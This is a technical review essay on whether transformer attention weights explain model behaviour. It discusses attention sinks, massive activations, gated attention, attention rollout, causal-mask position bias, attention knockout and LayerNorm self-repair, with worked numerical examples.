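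Where the problem arises depends on where the normalisation sits. In post-norm, the sum goes straight into LayerNorm, so contributions to one token in one layer share a divisor, and you can compare them without knowing it. In pre-norm, LayerNorm acts on each attended token before the head reads it:

$$x_i'=x_i+\sum_j\alpha_{ij}f(\operatorname{LN}(x_j)).$$

Here the divisor for token $j$ depends only on token $j$, and the token's contribution to the running sum can be calculated exactly. The next step then normalises $x_i'$, dividing all the contributions by the same number. The larger the running sum is by then, the less a given contribution matters. The final LayerNorm also divides the whole sum by one number, so an early contribution's effect on the output depends on what later layers add.

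### How common attention sinks are

The gap between weight and contribution is widest at attention sinks. In GPT-2 Medium, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024), the first token receives 52% of all attention. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count the heads that give the first token an average weight above some threshold. They use 0.3, and Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, use the stricter 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models:

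| Model | Threshold | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.3 | 77.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.3 | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78.3% |

Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in the largest model goes to the first token. But their table counts heads, so it shows only that the first token gets at least 63% of the attention.

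### How the first token becomes a sink

The softmax makes the attention weights from each token sum to 1, so a head must distribute that weight even when no token is relevant. It can keep its output small by attending to a token with a short value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest.

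The causal mask makes the first token a convenient choice, because it is the only token that all the others can attend to. It is also easy to recognise, because it attends only to itself and so the attention step applies the same linear map to it in every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows how the network uses this to give the token a very distinctive vector.

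In a few early layers, the MLP adds enormous values to a few coordinates of the first token's vector. Researchers call these values massive activations. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they come from the MLP in layer 7 and stay in the running sum until the MLPs in layers 35 and 36 cancel them. The MLPs in such models multiply two linear maps of their input, so the output can grow with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues found that each affected coordinate is roughly

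$$\lambda\,(s\cdot x)^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the normalised input and $s$ is a direction that these coordinates share. With 4,096 coordinates, $x$ has a length of 64. A token that points exactly along $s$ therefore gets $4{,}096\,\lambda$, while one with a cosine similarity of 0.1 gets only about $41\,\lambda$. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary triggered massive activations in first position, but rarely elsewhere. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer.

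RMSNorm then removes almost everything else from the vector. Take two tokens with the same massive activation:

$$(1000,\,1,\,-2,\,3)\;\to\;(2,\,0.002,\,-0.004,\,0.006),$$
$$(1000,\,-3,\,2,\,1)\;\to\;(2,\,-0.006,\,0.004,\,0.002).$$

Both become nearly $(2,0,0,0)$, so the heads receive almost the same input whichever token it was. The key matrix can map this constant vector to a direction that most queries share, which gives the token high scores, while the value matrix can map the same vector to nearly 0. Gu and colleagues found this combination in Llama 3 8B. From an early layer onwards, the first token's vector was far longer than those of other tokens, but its key and value vectors were much shorter than theirs. The first token still scored highly because its keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries.

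When a text repeats a single token, a model with rotary encodings gives every copy the same vector as the first, so all of them have massive activations. In Mistral-7B, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 97.5% to 0 on such texts, as the attention spread over all the copies. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the long vectors of first and repeated tokens to a small set of neurons.

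To test whether a sink needs to contribute anything, Gu and colleagues gave each head of a small model an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at 0. The sink moved entirely from the first token to this key, and the loss was practically unchanged (3.72 instead of 3.73). When they instead fixed the extra value vector to one of length 20, most heads stopped using the key and sinks returned to the first token. Heads evidently use sinks to place attention weight without adding to the output.

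But a token that adds nothing can still affect the output. Suppose a sink with a value vector of 0 has a weight of 0.9, and two other tokens have 0.05 each. If we delete the sink, the softmax gives the other two 0.5 each, and the head's output becomes ten times as long. The sink affects the output through the softmax's denominator, much as $a$ did through LayerNorm's divisor in the earlier example. A measure of contributions correctly assigns the sink 0, but it doesn't show how much the sink reduces the other tokens' contributions.

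### Sinks without massive activations

Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but neither requires the other. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the set-up at a time:

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm with RMSNorm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
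| Extra RMSNorm on each step's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Input-dependent gate shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

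Normalising each step's output prevents huge values from building up in the running sum, yet the sinks remain. Dynamic Tanh can't turn a massive activation into a nearly constant vector, but the model that used it had the most sinks, so it must mark the first token in another way. Massive activations combined with RMSNorm are therefore one way to produce a sink, and pre-norm makes this easy. Gu and colleagues found sinks in post-norm models too, though in fewer heads (13.5% compared with 18.2%). In those models, the massive activations appeared only before each LayerNorm.

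*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers another explanation for massive activations, arguing that during training a sink collects gradients from all the tokens that attend to it, and that massive activations limit these gradients. This is plausible because normalisation shrinks gradients when its input is large. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the gradients that flow through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. This agrees with Sun and colleagues that sinks can exist without massive activations, though the two accounts differ on what massive activations do for the model.

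### Useful or an artefact

Barbero and colleagues think sinks prevent over-mixing, the excessive averaging behind rank collapse. The researchers calculate an upper bound on how much a change in one token can affect another by multiplying the attention weights along each path through the layers and adding up the paths. If a sink takes 90% of the weight, only 10% is left at each step for moving information between other tokens. The bound doesn't account for changes in the attention weights when a token changes.

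As the theory predicts, small models trained on longer texts developed more sinks, with almost none at a length of 128 tokens. The larger Llama models also had more than the smaller ones. In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" changed the other tokens' representations much more when the start token was missing. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that relies on its start token may work poorly without it. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start token from the input of a small model that had always seen it in training, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

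Barbero and colleagues call sinks "necessary for effective long-context learning", but Sun and colleagues' results contradict this. Raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens hardly changed the share of heads with a sink (42.1% and 46.0%). When only positions from 1,024 onwards counted towards the loss, the share fell to 13.0% with no increase in perplexity. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads focus on nearby words by giving them a way to ignore distant ones. The two papers' results on training length may be compatible, since Barbero and colleagues used much smaller models and their shortest texts were half as long as Sun and colleagues', but the claim that sinks are necessary is harder to defend.

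*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the narrower claim that in tasks where the model should respond only to a trigger, the softmax creates the need for a sink, whatever the length of the text.

### Replacing the softmax or adding a gate

If sinks exist because the weights must sum to 1, removing that requirement should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In a smaller model, rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 brought the sinks back. This is strong evidence that the requirement to sum to 1 matters more than the softmax's exponential.

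A gate keeps the softmax but lets a head turn down its own output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output $c_i$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the attending token:

$$c_i'=c_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_g).$$

With this gate, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76. The gates added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra heads only lowered perplexity to 5.95. A version with one gate value per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.79.

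Removing attention sinks requires a separate gate for each head. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a gate shared across heads reduced massive activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token. In Sun and colleagues' models, fixed gates also had little effect on sinks, so a gate replaces a sink by switching the head off for some inputs and not others. The evidence on gates in softmax models extends only to texts of 128,000 tokens.

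These results suggest that sinks serve a useful function that a gate can serve better. That function may still be to prevent over-mixing, because a closed gate also stops a head from mixing tokens. If Barbero and colleagues are right, gated models that are deeper or trained on longer texts should close more of their gates. Measuring the average gate value in models with different depths and training text lengths would test this.

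Gated models have cleaner heat maps, but their attention weights still don't measure each token's contribution. A token with weight 0.9 contributes almost nothing if the gate is 0.01. If the gate has a separate value for each coordinate, it can also change how the tokens within a head rank by contribution. Suppose two tokens have equal weights and value vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A gate of $(0.1,0.9)$ turns the vectors into $(0.2,0)$ and $(0,0.9)$, so the token with the shorter original vector contributes more. To measure contributions in such a model, one has to apply the gate to each value vector before taking its length.

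## Whether a weight in a deep layer points to an input token

Applying the gate and taking lengths measures how much a position contributed, but not which words the contribution came from. In the first layer, position $j$ holds only word $j$ and its position encoding, but in later layers it holds a mixture of words. Suppose that in "The cat slept because it was tired", the vector at "it" comes 70% from "cat" and 30% from "it" after one layer. If a second-layer head at "tired" then gives "it" a weight of 0.9, a heat map highlights "it", but 63% of what the head collects comes from "cat" and 27% from "it".

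### How much of a token stays in place

In 2019, Brunner and colleagues tested whether a vector in BERT's later layers still identifies the input token at its position. They ran 21,723 tokens from 408 texts through the model and, for each of its 12 layers, trained a linear map from that layer's vectors back to the input vectors. A token counted as recovered if its mapped vector was closer to that token's input vector than to any other in the same text. The last layer's map recovered 93% of tokens, but a map trained on the first layer recovered fewer than 70% when applied to layers 11 and 12, so the way the network stores a token's identity changes with depth.

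The test is fairly easy to pass. The map only has to pick one token out of about 58, and the input vectors include position encodings, so recovering the position would be enough to identify the token. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, so position probably doesn't explain the whole result.

They also measured how strongly each vector responds to small changes in each input token. The token at the vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Through layer 3, every position responded most to its own token. By layer 6, 18% of positions responded more to some other token, and in the last two layers 30% did.

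The 30.6% seems to conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that, on average, about 81% of a token's vector comes from the token itself at each attention step. Part of the gap may come from how each group combined the contributions. Brunner and colleagues added the lengths of the separate contributions, while Kobayashi and colleagues added the other tokens' vectors first and measured the length of the sum. If a token's own contribution has length 10 and 57 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the token's share is 15% by the first method and about 57% by the second.

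In models that generate text, each position also has to predict the next word. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) found in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that the vectors switch from aligning with the input to aligning with the output deep in the network. A deep layer's attention weight on position $j$ may therefore reflect the model's guess for word $j+1$ more than word $j$ itself.

### Attention rollout

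Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing the weights back to the input. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $A^{(l)}$, mixes it half and half with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

$$R=\Big(\tfrac12I+\tfrac12A^{(L)}\Big)\cdots\Big(\tfrac12I+\tfrac12A^{(1)}\Big).$$

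The rollout entry $R_{ij}$ adds up all the paths from input token $j$ to position $i$, counting each path as the product of its weights. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path with weights 0.5 and 0.4 counts as 0.2 in rollout but can carry 0.4 in attention flow. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation for attention flow by 16.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder without a causal mask to predict whether the verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. To estimate each token's importance, they replaced it with an unknown-word symbol and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The rank correlations between importance and the classification token's weights were:

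| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw weights did well only in the first layer, where they apply to tokens that have not yet been mixed. Rollout scored 0.32 there, compared with 0.69 for raw weights. In that layer, rollout only raises the classification token's weight on itself relative to its other weights, so the drop must come from the change in that token's rank. In a DistilBERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, all three methods had almost no correlation with input gradients in the last layer (0.09, 0.13 and 0.14).

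Rollout would be exact for a stack with one head per layer and no residual connections, MLPs or LayerNorm, in the sense that the product of the attention matrices would give each input vector's coefficient before the value matrices are applied. In a real transformer, it leaves out the value vectors, MLPs and LayerNorm, and assumes that every residual connection is as strong as the attention output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" for the product itself, not for the exact evolution of the network's vectors.

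Averaging the heads can also assign credit to the wrong token. Suppose one head in the first layer copies token 1 to position 3, and another copies token 2 into different coordinates at the same position. If a second-layer head attends to position 3 and its value matrix uses only the first head's coordinates, the head gets information only from token 1, but rollout still gives tokens 1 and 2 equal credit.

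### What the mask does on its own

Even with no preference for any token, a causal mask makes the product uneven. Leave out the residual connection and let each of three tokens spread its attention evenly over the tokens it may attend to:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{last row of }A^2=\Big(\tfrac{11}{18},\ \tfrac{5}{18},\ \tfrac{2}{18}\Big).$$

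Token 3 gives each of the three positions a weight of one third in both layers, yet after two layers 61% of its vector comes from token 1. After the first layer, all three positions contain input from token 1, but only position 3 contains input from token 3.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the general formula for uniform causal attention. In a long text, the token at a fraction $x$ of the way through has an influence on the last position, relative to an even split, of

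$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac1x\Big)^{H-1}$$

after $H$ layers. Integrating this gives the first tenth of the text 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two, 80% after four and 97% after six.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that under a causal mask, the cumulative weight on the first token approaches 1 as attention layers are stacked, for any input text and even when attention isn't uniform. The theorem assumes bounded parameters and no residual connections. As in rank collapse, each layer moves some weight to earlier tokens, and weight that reaches the first token stays there. The same limit holds with a sliding window, but the guaranteed rate of convergence is slower for narrower windows. With a prefix mask, where every token can attend to the first $K$ tokens, the combined weight on those $K$ tokens approaches 1, and each keeps a share that doesn't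 vanish.

These limits match the positions where Gu and colleagues found attention sinks: the first token of the whole text under a sliding window, and all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask. But a sink is a large weight within one layer, and uniform attention produces the same cumulative bias without sinks, so the theorem doesn't explain why a head would learn one.

### Encodings that favour nearby tokens

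Some position encodings work against the mask. ALiBi subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the score of token $i$ for token $j$, so weights fall exponentially with distance. Over several layers, the effect is less simple. After $t+1$ layers, the cumulative weight on a token $x$ positions back is of the order of

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx},$$

which has its maximum near $x=t/(e^m-1)$. The binomial coefficient counts the paths, and more paths lead to distant tokens. For $m=0.8$ and 13 layers, the maximum is about 10 tokens back, although in every single layer each token gives itself the largest weight if the content is neutral. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* gives a similar result for rotary encodings, but with a much weaker decay and only when queries and keys start out nearly aligned.

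The experiments used small attention-only networks with a classifier on top. Each input had eight labelled items, followed by a query item whose label the network had to find. During training, the answer was equally likely to be at any of the eight positions. For the test, the researchers put the same item at two positions and compared accuracy when the earlier label counted as correct with accuracy when the later one did. Deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly under every positional encoding tested, and ALiBi's decay offset this more than rotary encodings did.

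The researchers also trained two-layer networks on data where the answer always matched the first or the last item. Networks with a causal mask and no position encodings learned to favour only the beginning, while networks with encodings learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. This weakness in the middle didn't appear when the researchers tried other placements of the answers, so the training data can shape position bias too.

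### What the residual connection holds back

Adding the half-strength residual connection to the three-token example changes the last token's weights to $23/72$, $17/72$ and $32/72$, so the middle token now has the least influence. Language models similarly use information from the middle of a long text less well than information at either end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle".

In a deep network, one half is far too low a share for the residual connection. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the attention step's share $\lambda$ in each layer from the lengths of its output, its input and their sum. If the running sum has length 10 and attention adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the formula gives $\lambda=0.05$. With this share in each of 32 layers, 18% of the last token's vector would stay in place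 through the residual connections alone, compared with one part in 4 billion if $\lambda$ were one half.

They compared three versions of rollout with the measured influence of each position on the next-token prediction, averaged over many texts, in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The table gives the average distance that influence would have to move to make the predicted profile match the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length:

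| Measure of influence | Attention only | Residual counted as half | Measured shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 256 tokens | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Blanking out tokens, 256 tokens | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Gradients, 2,048 tokens | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The agreement is impressive, especially for the five ALiBi models, where the predictions use no scores from the text. For the models with rotary encodings, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced the attention weights with contributions that include the value vectors and output matrices, so those results don't support reading raw weights. In two ALiBi models, counting the residual connection as half did almost as well on the longer texts (0.18 instead of 0.16, and 0.15 instead of 0.14).

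They also prove that, under assumptions that keep every permitted attention weight above a fixed minimum, the cumulative weight ends up on the first token if the shares $\lambda$ add up to infinity over infinitely many layers, but not if their sum is finite. A constant share of 5% therefore still moves the weight to the first token eventually, but a network with 32 layers may be far from that limit.

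Chowdhury objects that shares measured in trained models can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of training. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, Chowdhury found that both ends of a 2,048-token text already had more influence than the middle, with or without rotary encodings. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 100 before training and 1,000 after it. This is good evidence that the pattern can appear without training, but weaker evidence that the architecture causes it in trained models, because the training data could also have widened the gap between the ends and the middle.

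The formula for networks with residual connections includes paths that use attention in only one layer. With 24 layers and an attention share of 5%, those paths alone give a middle token 37% of what it would get from an even split across tokens. The formula therefore doesn't support Chowdhury's description of the middle as a "dead zone" of order $1/(H-1)!$.

### Losing information on the way

Even if a path exists, little of a token's information may get through. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) applies ideas from graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. One is over-squashing, where a fixed-size vector has to hold information from too many sources. Lee describes a 2024 proof by Barbero and colleagues that if two texts differ only in their last token, the vectors at the last position can become arbitrarily close as the texts get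 longer.

Averaging over more tokens gives each one less influence, as in Hahn's bound, and rounding can erase the small difference a token still makes. The last token loses less influence at its own position, because the residual connection carries its vector around the average, but information about earlier tokens can reach that position only through attention.

Lee also describes a "runway problem". Over three causal layers, 10 paths lead from token 1 to token 4, but only one leads from token 4 to itself, so later positions have many chances to process the first word, while only one position can process the last. Every layer updates the last token's vector, so Lee overstates the problem in claiming that the token has just one chance to refine it. Lee cites an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which blank "pause" tokens helped more at the end of the text than at the beginning, which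 fits this account.

### The baseline for an attention map

Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in a causal model, and recommended first normalising for how many tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) reports poor results from applying rollout to a causal model. On SQuAD, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the method *AtMan* proposes. On images, rollout put large values on the last two patches, possibly because of the mask.

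If we compare an attention map with equal weights on every token, we will mistake the mask's effect for a preference. Suppose the two-layer product for a real text of three tokens is $10/18$, $6/18$ and $2/18$. Token 1 has the largest share, but uniform attention under the causal mask would have given it $11/18$. Only token 2 exceeds its baseline, by 20% ($6/18$ against $5/18$). For a model with residual connections, the baseline should also include their measured strength and the position encoding. The position encoding is easy to include with ALiBi, because setting the content scores to zero leaves the distance penalty intact. Rotary encodings act on the queries and keys, so removing the content also removes the position signal. The average map over many unrelated texts of the same length is a reasonable substitute for the baseline.

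Dividing by a baseline helps us find which tokens mattered more than their positions would lead us to expect. It shouldn't be used to measure how much a token affected a prediction, because the gradients and blank-out tests show that tokens near the ends do have more influence on the output, and dividing would remove that effect of position.

### Reading a deep map directly

The case for reading a deep layer's attention map directly depends on the residual connections. Most tokens in BERT remain recoverable, and even in the last two layers 70% of positions respond more to their own token than to any other. Rollout with measured shares also predicts influence best when a substantial part of each vector stays at its own position.

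However, the largest contributor can still have a small share, and a median of 10.7% leaves almost 90% for the context. In Abnar and Zuidema's model, the raw attention weights in the middle layers were also almost unrelated to token importance, even though the residual connections were intact.

The evidence against reading the weights directly is stronger, because recovering a token from a vector shows only that the vector contains the token's identity. A head's value matrix may extract the context from that vector and discard the token. In the cat example, a linear map could recover "it" perfectly from a position where the head extracts only "cat".

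Whether a weight points to an input token probably differs between heads, and researchers could measure this for each head. They would split the vector at each attended position into the part from its own token and the part from the context, using gradients or the decomposition by Kobayashi and colleagues, and then apply the head's value and output matrices to both parts. If the token's own part supplied most of the result, they could read a weight on that position as a weight on the token. Otherwise they would have to trace the context part back through the earlier layers.

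## Whether changing attention changes the decision

Tracing a vector back to the input shows where its content came from, but not whether the output depends on it. A more direct test is to block the connection between two tokens and see how the output changes. Researchers can do this easily by setting an entry of the attention mask to $-\infty$, which stops one token from attending to the other in the layers and heads they choose. Everything the network computed before the first blocked connection stays the same.

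### Blocking one connection

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their value vectors would add 2, 0 and 4 to the score of the model's answer if they had all the attention. When the mask blocks one token, the softmax divides its weight among the others in proportion to what they already had:

| Blocked token | Weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.60 |
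| 1 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86, 0, 0.14 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.33 |

Token 1 supplied three quarters of the original output, and blocking it lowers the output by 0.6. Token 2 supplied nothing, yet blocking it raises the output by 0.69. In general, if $c$ is the head's output, blocking token $j$ changes it by

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(c-v_j).$$

The test therefore compares a token with the average of everything the head attends to. If a token's value vector equals that average, blocking it has no effect, however large its attention weight is. Blocking an attention sink can have a large effect even though the sink adds almost nothing to the head's output.

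Another way to cut the connection is to keep the weights and set the token's value vector to 0. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe this as having effectively the same blocking effect as the mask. Both methods stop the token's information, but only the mask redistributes its weight to the other tokens. In the example, setting token 1's value vector to 0 would lower the output by 1.2, while doing the same for token 2 would leave it unchanged.

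### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues called the masking method attention knockout and used it to study how language models recall facts. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", with "Apple" as the correct continuation. They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and the largest GPT-2, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. They stopped the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in all heads within a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved this window through the network.

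Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") first and about the subject afterwards.

Geva and colleagues also checked how often an attention step's output at the last token, read on its own, already had the model's answer as its top word. For GPT-2, the shares of prompts where this happened in at least one layer were:

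| What the last token could not attend to | Prompts |
|---|---|
| nothing blocked | 68.2% |
| the subject | 30.2% |
| everything outside the subject, including itself | 31.5% |
| only itself | 39.4% |
| everything except itself and the last subject token | 44.4% |
| everything except the first token | 0% |

They infer from the 44.4% that the critical information sits at the last subject token and the last token. But redistributed attention weight may explain part of this result. With every other token blocked, these two share all the weight, including what would have gone to the first token, GPT-2's usual attention sink.

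Further experiments suggest that the attention weight itself carries little information about the fact. The vector at the last subject token encoded many words related to the subject, but the answer ranked only about 1,000th among them on average, and the attention step moved it to first place. When Geva and colleagues cancelled the early MLP outputs at that position, the share of subject-related words fell by about 88%, while cancelling the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. A heat map that linked "by" to "Music" would mark the right position, but it would not show that the answer also came from the MLPs and the head's own matrices.

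After a knockout, information can still reach the last token by other routes. The token may already have received it in an earlier layer, or may get it through a third token. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several layers at once to reduce the first problem. Because other routes may remain, a small drop is weak evidence that a direct connection didn't matter, though a large drop is good evidence that it did.

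Both models are old, and attention and MLPs may play different roles in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to factual recall at the last subject token. That experiment blocked the outputs of whole attention layers and MLPs instead of single connections, so it doesn't show which tokens the attention layers had to attend to.

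### What LayerNorm puts back

Removing part of a network also changes the divisor in the next LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output on an unrelated text. The score of the correct next token often fell by less than the head had directly contributed, because later parts of the network compensated, an effect called self-repair.

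Let $S$ be the final LayerNorm's divisor before the replacement and $S'$ the divisor after it. Let $D$ be the change in the head's direct contribution to the correct token's score, calculated with the old divisor. If nothing else in the network responds, the score changes by

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\times\text{old score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,D .$$

Suppose the old score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head lowers the LayerNorm divisor from $S$ to $S'$, with $S/S'=1.02$. The score loses 0.51 directly but gains 0.2 from the smaller divisor, so it falls by 0.31. If the ratio were 1.05, the score would fall by 0.025, and the head would look almost irrelevant.

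The divisor tends to fall because a head that strongly supports the correct token usually points the same way as the rest of the vector, so removing it shortens the vector. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most, the divisor fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from another text, 99% with its average output, and 100% with 0. For another head in that layer, replacing the output with 0 sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token.

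Across several models, LayerNorm restored around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers. Rushing and Nanda call this figure directional, and there are two reasons to treat it with caution. They capped each value between 0 and 100%, so cases where LayerNorm made the loss worse count as 0%. They also describe the same result as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head contributed 1.0 and the network restored 0.5, including 0.3 from LayerNorm, LayerNorm's share would be 30% of the contribution but 60% of the repair.

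The rest of the repair comes from later heads and MLPs. Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of a head's contribution, so removing the head also removes the cancellation. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda suggest holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed during such experiments, or at least not substituting 0 for the head's output. Fixing the divisor gives a better estimate of what the head contributed, while letting it change shows what the model would do without the head. In the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm's division, the two results would differ only through the later heads and MLPs.

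### Adding attention instead of removing it

If a large weight makes a token influential, raising the weight should change what the model does. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tests this on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which might carry context forward. The experiment adds a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every such token, in all layers and heads of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models.

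With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens, measured five positions back, rose by between 16% and 24% in relative terms. In OPT the average went from 0.0113 to 0.0131, so little of the total attention moved. The rise is also small for a constant this large. If these tokens had half of a head's weight, adding 2 to their scores would give them 88%. The average may come mostly from heads that already focused on these tokens and had little room to change.

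The results were:

| Model | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | harm of up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | average gain of 1.6 points at 10 to 30 tokens, loss of 0.3 at 40 to 90 |

The paper concludes that these tokens matter through what their vectors contain, and that average attention is largely descriptive. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because it confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while most of the null results concern longer distances. The paper's only formula for "degradation", the quantity measured in percentage points, uses attention weights, so it is unclear how far the percentage points describe the model's predictions. Pushing all heads towards the same tokens could also help some and disrupt others, with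 no net effect.

A second experiment in the paper placed four made-up facts in a text and tested whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. Attention fell more with distance in LLaMA-1B (by 90%) than in OPT (by 82%), so OPT should do better if attention matters. The paper wrongly presents the result as the opposite of what attention would lead us to expect. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether attention matters.

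### Deleting words

An easier test than those so far changes the text instead of the network. It checks whether the words with the most attention are enough to preserve the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ran it on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, using 500 examples per task. They kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention and compared the result with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so chance would give 50%.

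The random sets matter because text with 80% of its words missing is an unusual input. Without them, one can't tell whether a prediction stayed the same because of the particular words that remained or would have stayed the same if almost any words had been kept.

Basu and Chakraborty removed the other 80% in two ways, by deleting the tokens or by replacing them with tokens from other examples. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, changing the method moved attention's win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement, while in Qwen 2.5 the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%.

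When the same tests were run on gradients, attention had the higher win rate under deletion in 25 of the 28 combinations. Gradients did worse than chance in 14, compared with four for attention. This is evidence against treating gradients as the obvious replacement for attention weights, but the gap depends on the set-up. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the win rate for gradients stayed above 83% with both methods, while attention fell below chance with one of them. Rewording the prompt also moved GPT-2's win rate for attention on film-review sentences between 43% and 73%.

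Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between win rates and how well the chosen tokens matched the words people marked as reasons. This supports the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

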